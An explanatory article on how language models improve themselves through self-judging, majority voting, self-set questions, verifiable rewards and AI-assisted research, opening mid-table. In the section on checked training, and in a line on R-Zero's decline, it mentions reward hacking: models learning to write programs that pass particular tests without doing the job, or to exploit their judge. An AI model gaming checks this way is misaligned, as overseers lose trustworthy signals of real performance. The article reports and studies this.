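| 72 billion | 41.5% | 0.3 points | 8.8% | 17.0 points |

Judging an answer to a trivia question takes the same knowledge as giving it. A model that doesn't know the capital of Australia can't tell whether "Canberra" is right, so having models judge their own answers improves accuracy almost not at all, whatever their size. A sudoku solution is much easier to check than to find, and the answers the largest model kept after checking were nearly three times as accurate as its answers overall. But the smaller models couldn't even check solutions. Song and colleagues suspect this is because pretraining data includes very little checked sudoku, though it includes plenty of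 checked mathematics.

Combining judging methods can also work better than using one. The 72-billion-parameter model gained 2.1 to 2.5 points with each of three methods alone, and 3.7 points when an answer had to pass all three.

### Sharpening

A model that judges itself gets no outside information, so it can improve only by making better use of what it already has. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) call this sharpening in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*. In their account, a model often gives good answers a high probability but fails to produce them because it writes one token at a time.

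For example, suppose a model gives a 60% probability to starting an answer with "Add" and 40% to starting with "Divide". After "Add", no continuation has a probability above 40%, but after "Divide", one has 90%. A program that always picks the most likely next token starts with "Add" and ends up with an answer whose probability is at most 0.6 × 0.4, or 24%. The answer that starts with "Divide" has a probability of 0.4 × 0.9, or 36%. Calculating the probability of a finished answer is easy, but finding the most probable answer can require an enormous search.

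The researchers tested this by drawing 50 answers to each question and keeping the one the model gave the highest probability. Across seven models and six tasks, this often did better than taking the most likely token at every step. When they fine-tuned some of the models on the selected answers, those models improved significantly without drawing 50 answers each time.

Sharpening works only if a model's more probable answers also tend to be right and the good answer appears among the samples. If the good answer has a probability of one in a thousand, 50 samples will include it only about 5% of the time. Huang and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning can in theory overcome this limit by deliberately exploring unlikely answers, whereas training on filtered samples depends on how often the original model produces good ones.

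### How a vote can reinforce a mistake

The simplest way to judge answers is by majority vote, which helps only where the model's most common answer is right. Repeated training on the majority answer makes right answers more frequent on those questions and less frequent on the others. For example, a model might give the right answer to one question 40% of the time and each of three wrong answers 20% of the time. On another question, it might give the right answer 30% of the time, one wrong answer 45% and another 25%. The table shows what happens if each round of training doubles the weight of the most common answer relative to the others.

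| Training rounds | Question 1: right answer | Question 2: right answer | Question 2: commonest wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 30% | 45% |
| 1 | 57% | 21% | 62% |
| 2 | 73% | 13% | 77% |
| 3 | 84% | 7% | 87% |

This assumes that the developer draws enough answers to identify the model's most likely one. With only five draws, and ties broken at random, the vote is right 51% of the time on question 1 and 27% on question 2. Drawing more answers raises the first percentage and lowers the second.

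By the third round, the model gives its most common answer about equally often on both questions. Average accuracy can still rise if the most common answer is right on most questions, but the remaining errors become harder to remove because the model rarely gives any other answer.

### The model as its own judge

In *Self-Questioning Language Models*, Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) used voting to train a model that also wrote its own questions. They gave a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model only a topic, such as algebra word problems. The model acted as both a proposer, which wrote a question, and a solver, which answered it several times. The solver earned a reward of 1 for each answer that matched the majority and 0 for each that didn't. The proposer earned a reward if the solver's answers were neither all the same nor all different, so it learned to avoid questions that were too easy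 or too hard.

For programming, the proposer also wrote five tests, and the solver's reward was the share its program passed. The table shows accuracy on separate test questions and includes a comparison in which the researchers rewarded the model only for using the right format.

| Test | Before training | Rewards for format only | Rewards for matching the majority or passing tests |
|---|---|---|---|
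| Three-digit multiplication | 79% | 83% | 95% |
| Linear equations | 44% | 55% | 60% |
| Programming problems | 32% | | 39% |

Most of the gain on multiplication came from the voting, but about 11 of the 16 points gained on linear equations came from format alone. Song and colleagues had the same problem. Two of their models improved more in the first round than the gap allowed, because they had also learned to present answers in the format the marking program required.

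*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a model loses by judging itself. It used puzzles about islanders who are either knights, who always tell the truth, or knaves, who always lie. The solver must work out who is which from their statements. The puzzles suit this purpose because a program can generate them with exactly one solution and make them harder by adding islanders.

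Google's Gemma 3 4B answered each training puzzle several times and judged each answer repeatedly. The researchers used answers the model usually judged correct as good examples and those it usually judged wrong as bad examples, and they discarded answers with mixed judgements. They then trained the model to prefer the good examples. In a second set of runs, they replaced the model's judgements in the latest round with the true solutions. The training puzzles had two or three people, and the test puzzles had two to eight.

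| Round | Model judges every round | True solutions judge the latest round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.0% | |
| 1 | 40.7% | 46.6% |
| 2 | 43.3% | 53.2% |
| 3 | 44.1% | 52.6% |

Self-judging improved accuracy, even on puzzles harder than those in training. On puzzles with six to eight people, accuracy rose from 10% to about 20%. Most of the gain came from the first round, and the third added less than a point, well within the variation between runs. A single round with true solutions then raised accuracy by around ten points, so the model could still learn from the puzzles when its own judgement had almost stopped helping.

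A larger model came much closer to matching training on true solutions. Qi and colleagues had Gemma 3 12B criticise and revise its wrong answers, then trained it on pairs where it judged the original answer wrong and the revision right. Its score rose from 47.5% to 52.8%, compared with 53.6% for training on true solutions. The same method didn't improve a 1-billion-parameter model. The comparison covers one round on one kind of puzzle, so it doesn't show that large models can generally do without outside answers.

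Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, describe this levelling off with a formula. They track the uncertainty of a model's ordinary answers, U_s, and of the best answers it selects from several attempts, U_v. They assume that both fall at rates that depend on the difference between them, and that U_s falls faster. The difference then shrinks, and with it the pressure to improve:

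U_s(t) ≈ U_final + c × e^(−rt)

Here t is training time, r sets how quickly the gains run out and c is the total improvement. In the simplest version, if ordinary answers improve twice as fast as selected ones, they improve by twice the initial gap before catching up. A larger initial gap therefore leads to a better final result. The curves fitted several models and datasets well. However, the formula describes a model's uncertainty, which also falls when the model settles on the wrong answer to question 2.

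### When self-set questions go bad

R-Zero is the best-studied loop in which a model writes its own questions and marks its own answers. It starts with two copies of a model. The first learns to write questions on which about half of the second's answers agree, and the second learns to give the majority answer. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) report in *R-Zero* that this method raised the scores of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small pretrained model, by 6.49 points in mathematics and 7.54 in general reasoning.

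Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) later ran the loop for longer in *Questioning the Questions*. The same model's average on seven mathematics tests rose from 46.2 to 49.1 by the third round, then fell to 34.6 by the tenth. The peak gain was less than half of that in the original article, perhaps because the tests and settings differed.

They traced part of the decline to the questions. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, examined samples from each round and judged 76.5% of the questions valid in the first round but only 39.5% in the fifth. The invalid ones had missing conditions, contradictory assumptions or ambiguous definitions. R-Zero's filter, which keeps questions on which the solver's answers partly agree, lowered the valid share in the fifth round further, to 28%. A question with a missing condition can easily produce scattered answers, so it can look like a usefully difficult one.

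Li and colleagues tested whether bad questions caused harm by training the model on 1,273 questions, 507 of them invalid, and then repeating the training with those 507 repaired. The average score was 46.5 with the invalid questions and 49.9 with the repaired ones. The questions had also become repetitive. In the fifth round, three types made up about 60% of a sample of questions that passed the filter. R-Zero penalises repetition by comparing wording, and it had split the largest type into 22 groups.

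The improved version, R-Quest, first trains the solver to recognise invalid questions. A copy of the original model then compares each new question with eight others, and R-Quest rejects the question if any of them is of the same type. If 10% of the questions are of one type, a new question of that type passes about 43% of the time (0.9^8). If 30% are, it passes only about 6% of the time. R-Quest reached its best score, 51.9, in the tenth round. But GPT-5.6 Sol supplied the labels used to train the solver to recognise invalid questions, so the loop was not completely closed.

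In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero for 15 rounds, and accuracy peaked in the fourth. After each round they trained a small language model on that round's questions and answers, then measured how much worse it predicted the next round's. This difference reached zero in the third round. They recommend stopping when the difference stays below a tenth of its first value for two consecutive rounds. Other researchers blame the decline in accuracy on models learning to exploit the judge, on loss of variety, or on models becoming no better at judging answers than at producing them. All of these could happen in the same run. A stopping rule prevents the decline whatever its cause, but it can't raise accuracy further.

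A small amount of outside data seems to help considerably. *D²Evo* (2026) describes a similar loop that starts from 1,400 questions with known answers. On Qwen3-4B-Base, it beat R-Zero by 4.4% on average across seven mathematics tests and also beat training on a full labelled dataset about twelve times as large.

### Checks from outside

AlphaZero, the chess and Go program, became stronger than the best human players by playing against itself, without studying any human games. Before each move, it searches through possible continuations, which usually finds a better move than its network would have chosen alone. The network then learns to predict the moves the search selects and the winner of the game. The rules provide a perfect check on who won, so the program never learns from a wrong result, whereas two copies of a language model can agree on a wrong answer. AlphaZero needed no information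 beyond the rules, because the rules determine which moves are good.

Language models' answers in mathematics and programming can also be checked automatically. A program can compare a final answer with the known one, a proof checker can test each step of a formal proof, and a computer can run code against tests. Researchers call training on the results of these checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek applied this method directly to a pretrained model, without first showing the model any worked reasoning.

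A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, scores several attempts at a question and compares each with the group:

advantage = (score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Suppose one of eight attempts is right and scores 1, and the rest score 0. The average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. The right attempt has an advantage of 2.6, so training makes it much more likely. Each wrong attempt has an advantage of −0.38 and becomes slightly less likely. If all eight attempts are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

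Developers usually need people to supply the questions and answers. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) replaced both with a model that writes small programs and a computer that runs them. The model then has to predict a program's output, find an input that would produce a given output, or write a program from examples of its inputs and outputs.

The model earns rewards both for setting tasks and for solving them. The reward for setting a task is 1 − s, where s is the share of attempts in which the model solves it, but the reward is zero if the model always or never solves it. The model earns 0.875 for setting a task it solves in one of eight attempts, and 0.125 for setting one it solves in seven of eight.

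Training raised the average scores of coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points. The larger models gained more, although three models are too few to establish a trend. Two 7-billion-parameter models also improved in mathematics, by 10.9 and 15.2 points, after training only on programs. Coding models trained on human-written coding problems had improved in mathematics by only 0.65 points on average.

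The "zero" in the title refers only to the questions and answers used in this stage of training. The models had already been pretrained on an enormous amount of human text, and their answers were checked by a computer that ran the programs. If a model consistently predicts that a program prints 7 but the program prints 8 when run, the reward is based on the 8, whereas a vote among the model's own answers would have confirmed the 7.

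### New ability or likelier answers?

Researchers disagree about whether this training teaches a model to solve new problems or makes it more likely to give answers that it could already produce. They test this with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the chance of solving a problem in one attempt is p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Training can raise a model's score when it gets one attempt at each problem but lower its score when it gets many. Suppose a model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 2% of the time. After training, it solves the first 60% of the time and never solves the second. Its average score on one attempt rises from 6% to 30%, but given hundreds of attempts at each problem, it would almost certainly have solved both before training and now solves only the first.

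| | One attempt | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6% | 93% |
| After training | 30% | 50% |

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue and colleagues (2025) compared models trained on checked answers with the models they had started from, using mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. The researchers concluded that the training mostly made models more likely to produce solutions they could already reach.

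One objection is that many attempts also give a model more chances to guess correctly. Answers in the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues read some of the successful solutions to hard problems and found valid reasoning, so guessing can't explain all the successes.

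*ProRL* (2025) argues that earlier experiments trained models too briefly and on too few kinds of problem. The chip company Nvidia trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. It limited how quickly the model could drift from its earlier behaviour, so that the model wouldn't settle on a few kinds of answer. The trained model beat the original over a wide range of k, the number of attempts allowed per problem, and solved some tasks on which the original failed in every attempt. The gains were largest where the original had been weak.

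Failing every attempt doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem. If its chance of success on each attempt is 1 in 10,000, then 256 attempts will find a solution only 2.5% of the time. The distinction between solutions a model could already reach and new ones also matters less when solutions are long, because a solution can be new for practical purposes even if the model could already do every step. If a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time, it will solve the problem about once in 170,000 attempts. If training raises the success rate on each step to 90%, it will solve the problem 35% of the time.

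The evidence is clearer for models that judge themselves. In 2026 Qi and colleagues found that self-judged training improved success on the first attempt but left success within 32 attempts largely unchanged. Song and colleagues had earlier found that success over many attempts fell with each round. Sharpening explains both results well. With an outside check, the results of Yue and colleagues probably hold for short training on familiar problems, while *ProRL* suggests that long and varied training can do more. The gain in first-attempt accuracy is useful in either case, because a user who asks a question once can't pick out the one good answer in 256.

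### Where checked training runs out

A model can't learn from a problem that it never solves. If its chance of success is one in a thousand, eight attempts will include a success less than 1% of the time. More attempts help but take more computation. Developers can also start with easier problems. Qi and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model reached 44.8% when it trained on small puzzles before larger ones, compared with 41% when it trained on both together. In programming, giving credit for each test passed lets a model learn from a partly working program.

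A checker that occasionally accepts wrong answers does the most damage on hard problems, where few of the model's answers are right. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. If 10% of a model's answers are right, about 69% of the accepted ones are right. If only 1% are right, about 17% of the accepted ones are, so most of the training data is wrong. Training also rewards any answer that passes, so a model may learn to write programs that pass the particular tests without doing the job, which researchers call reward hacking.

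Loss of variety makes both problems worse. A model that writes the same kind of answer every time is less likely to find a better one. Song and colleagues suggest that their models lost rare correct answers because the models couldn't recognise them as correct.

Many fields have no easy and reliable check. No program can confirm that a history essay is insightful or that legal advice will hold up in court. When Qi and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B on its own judgements of varied questions, including proofs and open-ended science questions, its score rose by 1.6 points on a general mathematics test and 2.9 on problems with tables, whereas it had gained about ten points on the islander puzzles. The researchers suspect the gains were smaller because the model could not reliably tell a sound argument from a plausible but flawed one, although the change of questions may also have contributed.

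Training on checkable subjects can somewhat improve a model's performance in other subjects, as training on programming did for mathematics in *Absolute Zero*. For factual questions, a developer can connect the self-improvement loop to a source of facts. *Dr. Zero* (2026) describes a pair of models that write and answer questions using a search engine. They start without human-written questions or answers, but what they learn through the search engine comes from outside the models.

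### Models that help with AI research

A model can also improve its successors by doing research. It might suggest a change to the training method, write the code, train two small networks, one with the change and one without, and compare their losses. This loop is open because the results add new information.

In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) distinguish systems that get better at tasks from systems that also get better at improving themselves. They argue that no deployed system has convincingly become better at improving itself. Even the Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental program that rewrites its own code, depends on outside tests to decide which changes to keep.

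AI companies are handing more of this research to their models. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise the work Claude leads, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these percentages.

Claude's share of the work is also different from the gain in speed. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The gain would be smaller if Claude's share consisted of quick tasks, and larger if Claude also helped people with the remaining 74%.

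Cunningham and colleagues judged in September 2026 that the feedback from AI to AI research was not yet self-sustaining. Feedback is self-sustaining when each gain leads to another at least as large, so research keeps speeding up without people supplying new ideas or more computers. With weaker feedback, a better model might speed up research by 10%, and the faster research might lead to another 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. Without that help, those gains would add up to 20% and then stop.

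Experiments also take time and money. A model could write a hundred promising training recipes in an afternoon, but someone has to pay for the computers needed to test them, and a recipe that works on a small network may fail on a large one.
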